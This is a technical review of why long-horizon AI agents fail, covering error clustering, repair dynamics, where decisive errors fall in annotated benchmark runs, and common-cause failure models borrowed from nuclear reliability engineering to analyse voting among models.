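*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for deviations that make further deviations more likely in ordinary runs. It used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. For 515 model-task pairs, at least one of the three runs succeeded and at least one failed. Comparing runs within a pair rules out differences between models or between tasks as explanations for why some runs failed.

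For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. This list is the task's *canonical path*, and a call to any other tool is a deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between a run's tools and the list was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs than in failed ones. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, the second call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate if the first had deviated than if it had stayed on the path. Overall, 18.1% of calls were deviations.

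The calculation subtracts each run's own average rate of deviation, so deviations do not appear to cluster just because some runs are worse than others. If anything, the result slightly understates the clustering, because each run has only about 23 pairs of neighbouring calls, and subtracting an average taken over so few calls makes neighbouring calls look less alike than they are.

Lee argues that the effect is causal because only random sampling distinguishes one run from another. Random sampling makes the runs comparable at the start, and the choice of first tool did not predict success, but the later calls are not randomly assigned. Anything that happens during a run can influence several calls in a row. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, all to listed tools except for five consecutive calls to an unlisted tool that a subtask in the middle requires. Four of those five calls are followed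 by another unlisted call, compared with one of the 14 listed calls that have a call after them. The difference is 73 percentage points, although no unlisted call caused the next. A temporary misunderstanding would produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear whether deviation causes failure. Successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in how far they deviated during the first half, and the gap was largest at the end. The lists can include tools for saving the result and declaring the task finished, and a run that fails for some other reason may never use them, which would lower its overlap. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-overlap third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%, but did not test this.

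Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could cause both closer adherence and success, and proposes an experiment that would change the path of one copy of a run and leave the other unchanged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* still treats both the study and the injected-history experiment as support for a causal claim. That seems too generous to the study, which shows that deviations cluster within runs but not that one causes the next. Using an unlisted tool is also not necessarily a mistake.

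### What changes when errors can be repaired

Models often reach the right answer even when researchers plant an error in their work. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a model's written reasoning and had it continue from there, using only problems it had originally solved. The model explicitly corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without correcting it in 45%, and reached a wrong answer in the remaining 28%. Agents recovered less often in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026). One wrong value in the first tool call raised the share of wrong answers from 52% to 75%, and agents failed 55% of the tasks they had answered correctly without the error. Agents may also correct their own mistakes less often than planted ones.

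Adding self-conditioning to Miranda's two-state process shows how self-conditioning and repair interact. A run is *clean* if it contains no uncorrected errors and *contaminated* otherwise. The chance of an error at each step is 1% in a clean run, and self-conditioning raises it to b in a contaminated run.

If the first error is fatal, b has no effect on success, because later errors can only lower the average step accuracy.

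Now suppose the agent can repair errors, and that a run succeeds if it is clean at the end. At each step of a contaminated run, there is a 10% chance of repairing one error and a chance b of adding another. The number of uncorrected errors then falls by 0.10 − b per step on average, so a run with one error takes an average of 1/(0.10 − b) steps to become clean. Clean periods last 100 steps on average. In the long run, the share of time a run is clean is therefore

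(0.10 − b) / (0.01 + 0.10 − b).

| Chance of a new error in a contaminated run, b | Average time to become clean | Clean in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no self-conditioning) | 11 steps | 90% |
| 5% | 20 steps | 83% |
| 8% | 50 steps | 67% |
| 9% | 100 steps | 50% |
| 10% or more | no finite average | 0% |

Mild self-conditioning does little damage because the agent repairs errors much faster than it adds them. When b is near 10%, even small increases cause much more damage. Above 10%, errors accumulate faster than the agent can repair them, and some runs never return to zero errors. Short tasks are partly protected because 37% of 100-step runs have no errors.

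As long as repair outpaces new errors, the length curve levels off instead of falling to zero. The scale curve can also become much sharper than in the independent-step model. Suppose b is 12% and a better model halves every error rate, while the chance of repair stays at 10%. On a 10,000-step task, success rises from practically zero to 89%. If every error were fatal, the same improvement would leave success practically at zero.

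In the model, the agent repairs one error at a time. If a single repair removes every error, new errors no longer delay the return to a clean state, and the long-run share stays at Miranda's 91% for any b. A fresh start from a correct record of the task removes all errors at once, which may be why deleting old turns helped in the running sum and an outside reminder restored Serval's counter.

Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a third state for such failures. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Raising the chance of repair from 0 to 25% per step increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. That share still declines exponentially in the long run, but at about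 0.5% per step instead of 3%.

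## Where along a run do the decisive errors occur?

When researchers annotate failed agent runs step by step, they usually place the error that caused the failure in the first third of the run. One large study found that these errors came later on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. Early errors don't show that early steps are harder, because on a task that an agent usually fails, the first error tends to come early even if the agent is equally likely to err at every step.

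### What the annotators found

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents share a task. They defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom as the step where the agents gave the failing answer or the run ended. For the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures on research questions, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run, but this adds little information, because the symptom is usually near the end by definition. Of these 88 runs, 59 came from a system with a median run of nine steps, and 18% of a run that long is around the second step.

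The agents usually ignored evidence of the error, but in 34 runs they responded to a problem, typically by retrying or changing the plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it, often because the new plan kept the false belief behind the old one. Full repairs would be rare in any sample of failed runs.

The language model Claude did all the annotation without using the human labels of the decisive mistake. Wang and colleagues then compared the step Claude marked as the origin of the error with the step humans had labelled. The two matched exactly in 40 of the 88 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin can be compatible with the human label, because the decisive mistake may stem from a false belief already in the plan. Agreement within one step was 66% for the system with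 short runs and 45% for the one with long runs. Random guessing would agree within one step about 30% of the time in a nine-step run.

Wang and colleagues also cite *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, as evidence that the first error comes early. But Zhao, Li and colleagues marked the *decisive error*, the error that determined the failure, which need not be the first. They used seven models and three agent programs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude drafted the labels, and two people checked each of the 1,184 failed runs and decided the final labels. The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps. The median point after which the agent never recovered was about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

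In one of these runs, a command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message at step 2. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The mistake became visible only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 1,851 runs on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench and 102 on BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. Of the runs released as a benchmark, 885 contain a mistake, and the table gives the results for these alongside those of the other two studies.

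| Study | Tasks | Step marked | Median position | Median run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Research questions | Earliest fault behind the failure | 18% of the run | 9 or 33 steps, depending on the system |
| Zhao and colleagues | Terminal-Bench | Decisive error | Step 7 | 27 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal-Bench | First mistake | Step 7 | 24 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | SWE-bench | First mistake | Step 14 | 23 steps |
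| Rahman and colleagues | BixBench | First mistake | Step 2.5 | 9.5 steps |

The two Terminal-Bench results are not independent confirmation of each other, because both studies took runs from an earlier collection called CodeTracer.

### How early would errors come with a constant hazard?

Suppose the hazard rate is constant, the first error is fatal, and failed runs continue to the same length as successful ones. If the success rate is S, the median position of the first error in failed runs, as a fraction of the run, is

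ln(2/(1 + S)) / ln(1/S).

| Success rate | Median position of the first error in failed runs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 34% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.15 |

The decisive error comes earlier in the run as the success rate falls, because an agent that would make several errors in a full run usually makes the first one early.

The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied succeeded in 34% of their runs, so this model puts the median decisive error 0.37 of the way through a run. The observed median is earlier, at about a quarter of the way through. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain this, even if early steps are no harder than later ones. If agents succeed 99% of the time on a third of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, the average success rate is still 34%, but nearly all the failures come from the hard tasks, for which the model puts the median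 at 0.15.

Failure can also change the length of a run. If a task needs 14 steps and the agent goes wrong at step 7, the error comes halfway through the necessary work. If the agent then spends 20 steps on useless repairs, the same error comes about a quarter of the way through a 27-step run.

The SWE-bench result is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard, which can't put the average first error beyond the middle of a run. Rahman and colleagues found an average first mistake at step 17.8 in runs averaging 27.8 steps. Either the hazard rises during the run or runs tend to end soon after a mistake. Their labelling rule may also contribute, because it counts only decisions the agent commits to. Many coding runs begin with reading files, which alone can't count as a mistake under this rule. The numbers also warrant some caution because the benchmark lists 600 SWE-bench runs, more than the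 565 in the collection it was selected from.

Other evidence suggests that many coding agents fail after they have found the right file. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Between 59% and 81% of the failed attempts had changed all the files that the reference solution changed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 12 tasks that none of 19 agents solved, although each needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten cases it misjudged where in the program's design to make the change or how far the change should go, for example by correcting how a wrong value was displayed without fixing its source. That decision looks like the kind of hard step that limits success on Checkers Jumping.

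### One early error or many small ones?

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, argue that failure comes from an accumulation of mistakes. They had five models attempt 200 tasks, and human annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Failed runs contained a much larger share of wrong steps on all four types of task:

| Tasks | Wrong steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs | Average length, failed | Average length, successful |
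|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 65% | 14% | 5.2 steps | 2.7 steps |
| GAIA (web research) | 63% | 12% | 7.8 steps | 4.0 steps |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 32% | 4% | 9.6 steps | 11.5 steps |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 48% | 8% | 15.8 steps | 12.6 steps |

A single early error can produce the same share of wrong steps as a series of new ones, so these shares don't show that failed runs contain many separate mistakes. Under the labelling rule, every later step that depends on an error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent makes one mistake at step 3 of an eight-step run and every later step depends on it, six of the eight steps count as wrong.

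The position of the first error is more informative, and it depends on the task. On HotpotQA and GAIA, Fan and colleagues found that a large share of first errors came at step 1, often because the model called a tool incorrectly or had no workable search strategy. On τ²-Bench, first errors tended to come later, when the customer-service agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request from the customer.

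Rahman and colleagues judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time. Runs with at least one wrong step averaged 7.5 wrong steps on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 on SWE-bench. Even in these runs, most steps were right. Wrong steps came in clusters. On Terminal-Bench, 58% of the steps that followed a wrong step were wrong, compared with 5% of those that followed a correct one. On SWE-bench, the figures were 40% and 3%. Self-conditioning could produce this pattern, but so could a misunderstanding that affects several steps or a difficult stretch of the task.

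Differences between runs must also play a part, with some runs having a much lower chance of a first mistake than others. On Terminal-Bench, a step that followed a correct one was wrong 5.3% of the time on average. If every such step had that chance of being wrong, a run of 31 steps would have no wrong steps about 18% of the time, but 55% of the runs had none. Variation in run length can explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

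Comparing mistakes with outcomes shows that the first mistake often doesn't decide the result:

| Outcome | At least one mistake marked | No mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 runs | 808 runs |
| Failed | 779 runs | 588 runs |

Agents still solved the task in 31% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but only 19% on Terminal-Bench. Rahman and colleagues suggest that failing tests help coding agents find and correct their errors. Noticing the mistake made little difference within either group. In software engineering, agents solved 76% of tasks whether or not their written reasoning acknowledged the error.

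Rahman and colleagues interpret the 588 failed runs without a marked mistake as failures that built up gradually. This is possible, but the labels don't show it. If many small errors had accumulated, the annotators should have marked at least some of them. The agent may also have taken reasonable steps but lacked a crucial piece of information, or the annotators may have missed its mistake. These runs also inflate the finding that about 84% of failed runs end on a step that looks correct, because a run with no marked mistake automatically counts as ending on one.

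Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed recovery attempts took 12. Overall, the Terminal-Bench results are more consistent with an early error that the agent fails to repair than with a steady build-up of unrelated mistakes. On SWE-bench, agents usually survive the first mistake, so its position is weak evidence of where the decisive one occurs.

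### Are failed runs longer?

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the version of SWE-bench, and varied more in length. Agents that go wrong may keep trying, but the difference could also arise because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, and solves nine out of ten easy tasks and one out of ten hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its successful runs average 24 steps and its failed runs 56, even though failing doesn't make any run longer.

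Mehtiyev and Assunção tested this explanation with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Differences in task difficulty therefore account for much of the original pattern.

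The second comparison also has a weakness, because its successful and failed runs come from different agents, and stronger agents may simply check their work more thoroughly. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't hold both the agent and the task fixed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) holds both fixed by comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. It warns that several systems for predicting failure may partly be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong.

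### What the labels leave open

The first mistake, the decisive error and the point of no return can be three different steps. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5. Rahman and colleagues' rule would put the first mistake at step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. That would be step 5, because the run could still have succeeded if the checker had rejected the invented fact.

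Chen and colleagues applied this definition to 220 failed runs and found that decisive steps were concentrated early in two systems and spread throughout the run in a third. One of the two was SWE-agent on SWE-bench tasks, where Rahman and colleagues had found relatively late first mistakes. The different definitions alone can't explain this discrepancy, because failure can't become inevitable before anything has gone wrong. However, the studies used different runs, and Chen and colleagues attribute the early failures to planning decisions, which Rahman and colleagues' annotators may have judged reasonable at the time.

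The point of no return is also hard to identify by reading a run. Failure is inevitable only if no continuation could succeed, and a model that chooses its actions partly at random might recover from almost any mistake that can be undone. Researchers could instead restart a run many times from each step and look for a sharp drop in the success rate, as Ko and colleagues did with mathematics solutions. This experiment is possible with the data from Chen and colleagues, which comes with working copies of the systems.

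Using language models as annotators adds uncertainty. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best model matched the human label in 27% of SWE-bench runs and 32% of Terminal-Bench runs. Incomplete logs also add uncertainty. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably identify the cause because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they were given. Who&When cases make up most of Wang and colleagues' sample.

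Identifying which early events cause failure requires comparing failed runs with successful ones. If 90% of failed runs begin with an unchecked assumption, that means little unless successful runs do so less often. Zhao and colleagues compared the two groups and found error signals in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). However, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This comparison favours the successful runs, because the researchers counted responses in failed runs only before the point of no return, while agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond.

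Some failures originate outside the model. Wang and colleagues searched the full Who&When collection for crashes and found them in 26 of the 58 runs from one system. The model provider's content filter had blocked a request, which stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding runs that crashed or timed out, but this may have removed some of the longest failed runs.

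## What do common-cause failure models from reliability engineering add?

Reliability engineers have modelled failures with a shared cause since the 1970s, mainly for nuclear power plants. Their models replace the assumption that failures are independent with one or a few extra parameters, which engineers estimate from failure records. For AI tasks, we can use these parameters to work out how much a shared cause can raise the chance that a whole chain of steps succeeds, and how little extra votes may improve a single step.

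A nuclear plant has spare pumps and emergency generators so that one failure doesn't disable a safety system. If each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But two generators of the same design can share a flaw, and a crew that sets a valve wrongly on one may do the same on the other. Redundant equipment therefore failed together more often than it would have if the failures were independent. The US study WASH-1400 brought "common mode" failures into nuclear risk analysis in 1975, as Stott, Britton and colleagues recount in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the study's method for setting the rates of these failures "extremely weak", and engineers spent the next decade developing better methods.

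### The beta factor

The simplest model, which Fleming introduced in 1975, divides a part's failures into two kinds. Let Q be the chance that a part fails when needed. A fraction β of that chance, the *common-cause fraction*, comes from events that disable every part in the group at once. The rest comes from causes that affect one part alone. The chance that two generators both fail is then approximately

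βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 1% and β = 0.1, this is 0.108%, about 11 times the 0.01% we would get if failures were independent. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so adding a third generator would barely help.

To estimate β, engineers divide the number of part failures that happened in shared events by the total number of part failures. Suppose the records for a pair of generators show 90 occasions on which one failed alone and five on which both failed together. The five shared events account for 10 of the 100 part failures, so β is 0.1.

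### Groups of three or more

In larger groups, some events disable only some of the parts. The *alpha-factor model* has a separate number for each size of event. If nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k of the m parts failed, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

An alpha factor is a share of events, whereas β is a share of part failures. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the formula that converts alpha factors into probabilities. The chance that one particular set of k parts fails together is

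Qₖ = (k × αₖ / αₜ) × Q / C(m − 1, k − 1).

Here αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ is the average number of parts that fail per event, so k × αₖ/αₜ is the share of part failures that occur in events of size k. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k parts that include a given part.

Suppose a group of three parts has had 90 single failures, six double failures and four triple failures, and Q is 1%. The formula gives Q₁ = 0.79%, Q₂ = 0.053% and Q₃ = 0.105%. If the system needs two working parts, its chance of failure is about 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃ = 0.28%, compared with 0.03% if the parts failed independently.

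The beta-factor model treats double failures as triple failures. Of the 114 part failures, 24 were shared, so β is 0.21 and the model's estimate of the chance that all three parts fail is 0.21%. The alpha-factor model gives about half that, because only four of the ten shared events disabled all three parts.

The calculation also depends on whether a plant tests all the parts together or tests one at a time and checks the rest only if that one fails. In one-at-a-time testing, an event that disables all three parts shows up whichever part is tested, but a single failure shows up only when its own part is tested. Shared events are therefore overrepresented in the records, and the formula for this kind of testing drops the factor k/αₜ. In the example, this lowers the calculated chance of system failure from 0.28% to 0.15%. Stott and colleagues argue that this formula is inconsistent with the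 definition of the alpha factors, because the failure rate estimated from such tests counts events instead of failed parts. When several AI models all answer every question in a test, the formula for parts tested together is the right one. If a developer calls the second model only after the first has failed, the counts need a correction.

### Random shocks

Shock models describe what produces shared failures, while beta and alpha factors only measure how common they are. In the *binomial failure rate model*, each part fails on its own at a constant rate, and shocks also hit the whole group at random times. Each shock disables each part with probability r, independently of the other parts. If r is 1, the shock is *lethal* and disables every part, as in the beta-factor model.

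The model has three parameters regardless of the number of parts, but the frequency of shocks is hard to estimate because nobody notices a shock that disables nothing. If each of three parts has a 30% chance of failing in a shock (r = 0.3), 34% of shocks disable none of them. Engineers have to estimate r from the number of parts that fail in the shocks they observe, then use it to estimate how many shocks they missed.

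*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to nine AI workers voting on a yes-or-no question. Each worker errs with probability p in the normal state and r in a shared failure state. Within either state, the workers err independently. In the failure state, extra workers help only if r is below one half, as with extra votes on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. If r is 0.6, a majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three workers and 73% of the time with nine.

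### A shared cause along 100 steps

Now suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right, with an error rate of 1% per step and a common-cause fraction of 0.5. Half of each step's errors come from a shared event that ruins all 100 steps at once. Such an event strikes only one run in 200. The other half are independent, at a rate of about 0.5% per step, so the success rate is about

0.995 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 60%,

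against 37% under independence. On a long task, a common-cause fraction of β makes the length at 50% success roughly 1/(1 − β) times as long. Here it doubles, from 69 steps to 137, and success still declines exponentially.

The fraction alone doesn't determine the benefit. A shared cause that affects more runs but does less damage in each could account for the same half of the errors:

| Runs affected | Error rate per step in affected runs | Error rate per step in other runs | Success at 100 steps |
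|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.50% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.51% | 58% |
| 25% | 2% | 0.67% | 42% |

In the last row, the cause is spread so thinly that the failures are nearly independent. A beta factor estimated from part failures would miss this difference because it treats every shared cause as lethal.

### Successive actions by one person

An agent working through a task resembles a human operator more than it resembles a group of pumps. Nuclear analysts treat operators separately, using methods such as THERP, the technique for human error-rate prediction, from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP asks how much more likely a person is to fail at one action after failing at the one before. If N is the ordinary failure probability of the second action, its probability after a failure is

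N + w(1 − N),

where w is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. When both actions have the same failure probability, w is the correlation between their outcomes.

The same level of dependence can be good or bad, depending on whether the second action checks the first or is the next step in the task. In the table, every action has a 1% chance of failure. The third column treats the second action as a check on the first, so an error gets through only if both fail. The last column is for a task that needs 100 actions in a row, each depending only on the one before it.

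| Dependence | Second action fails after a failure | An action and its check both fail | 100 actions all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.01% | 37% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% | 38% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% | 42% |
| High | 51% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Low dependence hardly changes success on the long task but makes an uncaught error six times as likely. High dependence raises success on the long task to 60%, the same as with a common-cause fraction of 0.5, but makes an uncaught error 50 times as likely. The third column matters most for an agent that checks its own work.

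The five values of w are conventions. Analysts choose a level largely by judgement, considering for example how closely two actions are related. They often set a minimum for the probability that a whole series of actions fails, because multiplying small numbers soon gives implausibly low results. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) proposed replacing the fixed levels with a network of causes. Dependence was still a critical source of uncertainty at that time, particularly for accidents in which operators must carry out a series of recovery actions under growing stress.

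Dependence should be easier to measure in AI agents, since researchers can record thousands of runs. If the error rate is stable along a run, the correlation between neighbouring steps is the error rate after a wrong step minus the error rate after a correct one. In the runs Rahman and colleagues annotated, this difference is 0.53 on Terminal-Bench, close to THERP's high dependence level, and 0.37 on SWE-bench, between moderate and high. Like the THERP levels, these values don't show what causes the dependence.

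### A shared cause among votes

Voting on a single step is a form of redundancy, so errors with a shared cause make it less reliable. Suppose each vote has a 5% chance of being wrong, all wrong votes give the same answer, and the common-cause fraction is 0.1. A shared cause then makes every vote wrong in 0.5% of steps. The remaining errors are independent and bring each vote's total error rate to 5%. With three votes, the step error rate is 1.1%, compared with 0.7% if all errors were independent.

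| Votes per step | Step error, independent | Step error, fraction 0.1 | 100-step success, independent | 100-step success, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% | 48% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 89% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.50% | 99.7% | 60% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50% | 100% | 61% |

The step error stays above 0.5% however many votes are added, so success on a 100-step task stays below 61%. When errors are rare, voting can multiply the task length at which success is 50% by at most about 1/β, which is ten in this example. If each vote has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, even a 50% chance of success on a million-step task, like the one MAKER completed, requires a common-cause fraction below about 0.0007.

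The 61% limit assumes that a separate shared cause can occur at each step. If the cause is instead a misread instruction that spoils every vote on every step of the same run, it ruins only 0.5% of runs, and unlimited voting could raise the success rate to 99.5%. So a designer needs to know how many votes and how many steps a cause affects.

### The claim to tolerate a correlation of 0.99

*The Six Sigma Agent* aims for 3.4 errors per million actions by having several models vote on every action. It allows for correlated errors with an equation that is essentially a lethal-shock model. With probability ρ, all votes share the same fate and are wrong with probability p. Otherwise they are independent. The error rate after voting is then

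(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent votes) + ρ × p.

The paper concludes that 11 votes, each with a 5% error rate, can meet the target even at a correlation (ρ) of about 0.99. But putting ρ = 0.99 into its equation gives an error rate of 4.95%, or 49,500 errors per million, which is barely lower than the 5% rate of a single vote.

The mistake is in the rearrangement. The tolerable correlation is (target − independent error rate) / (p − independent error rate). The paper's formula has p − target in the numerator, which gives one minus the tolerable correlation. Eleven votes can't meet the target at any correlation, because even independent votes would produce 5.8 errors per million. With 13 votes, the paper's minimum for this error rate, the tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

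The paper reports correlations of about 0.4 between samples from one model and 0.08 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.08, its equation predicts about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the achieved rate it reports of 3.4 per million.

Other patterns of errors with the same correlation can do more harm or less, so the equation also isn't the general upper limit that the paper presents it as. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) illustrates this with samples that fail 5.5% of the time and have a pairwise correlation of 0.12. If the correlation comes from lethal shocks, the error rate can't fall below 0.7% however many samples vote. The worst possible pattern leaves an error rate of 3.1%. In that pattern, about 3% of cases have an error rate just above 50%, so a large vote nearly always gets them wrong, and the others have an error rate of about 4%. If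 a third of cases instead had an error rate of 17% and the rest had none, the correlation would be the same, but voting would remove practically every error. Voting fails when most of the votes are wrong together, and the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often that happens.

### Three models reading hazard statements

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the beta-factor model to a working system that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website. An AI model in the system reads images of the page and extracts the official hazard statements. The researchers replaced that model with three and accepted a statement if a majority reported it. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances.

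On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini never failed. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model chosen as typical of those that teams run on their own machines, failed in 30 of 70. From these results, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated a range for the chance of failure on a typical mix of substances:

| System | Estimated chance of failure |
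|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 34–38% |
| Vote, predicted from the separate results | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote protected against the weakest model but was not clearly better than the best one. The software that combines the answers can also fail, and adding more models would not protect against that. If it failed 5% of the time, the predicted range for the vote would rise to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

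Raising the common-cause fraction from 0 to 1 increased the upper end of the prediction only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The change was small because Tunctürk and colleagues define the fraction as a share of the best model's failure probability, and that model, GPT-5-mini, hardly ever failed. Most of the predicted risk comes from Gemini and Qwen failing on the same substance and outvoting GPT-5-mini. The calculation treats those failures as independent apart from the small part shared by all three models, so it doesn't estimate the risk if Gemini and Qwen share a weakness.

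The runs contain little evidence on this point. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would fail in about three runs, but this never happened. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. Choosing one of the seven substances at random for Gemini and three for Qwen would produce no overlap 57% of the time. Repeating each substance ten times added runs but no new substances. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped.

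The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single model. The exception happened when Gemini's service was unavailable. Both remaining models then had to report a statement for it to count, and one missed it. The failure model did not include this situation.

### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A vote among the models, or any other method that selects one of their answers, can therefore be right at most 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3.0% and 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong at once.

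Chen compared this rate with predictions from the correlations between pairs of models. The standard method gives each model a score on each problem, made up of a part shared by all models and a part of its own, both following bell curves. A model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. When fitted to the average correlation, this method predicts that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.1% of problems. Fitting each pair's correlation separately raises the prediction only to 2.3%. A different curve, which allows for more extreme joint failures, gives 2.6%, still half the observed rate.

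The prediction depends heavily on which correlation is used. The average correlation between the models' right and wrong outcomes was 0.53, but the method requires the correlation between the underlying scores, which was 0.78. Chen reports first using the outcome correlation by mistake, which gave a prediction of 0.16% and made the observed rate look 32 times too high.

A lethal shock can explain why pairs are misleading. Suppose all models fail together on a share π of problems and otherwise fail independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

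π + (1 − π)aᵐ,

which levels off at π as models are added. In the bell-curve model it keeps falling towards zero, even if both models agree exactly about every pair. Chen's data show the gap widening as this predicts. With two models, the observed rate matched the prediction, and with all 67 it was about 2.5 times as high.

Even a more refined use of the pairwise figures would not be guaranteed to close the gap, because those figures don't determine how often three models are all wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are independent. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. With the same pairwise figures, they are never all wrong if the number of wrong models is always even, and they are all wrong on 25% of questions if that number is always odd.

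Nine models also failed together often in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

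k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is 2.2 for k = 9 and can't exceed 2.6 for any number of similar models. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine independent votes would have reached about 94%.

Item difficulty explained little of this shortfall, at least when Kohli measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed. A shared tendency to answer "contradiction" was more visible. That answer made up about half of the wrong answers on the items that every model missed, although it was the right answer to only 16.5% of all items. This looks like a common cause in the engineer's sense, but it may partly be a consistent difference between how models and people interpret the question.

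### Where the comparison with machine parts breaks down

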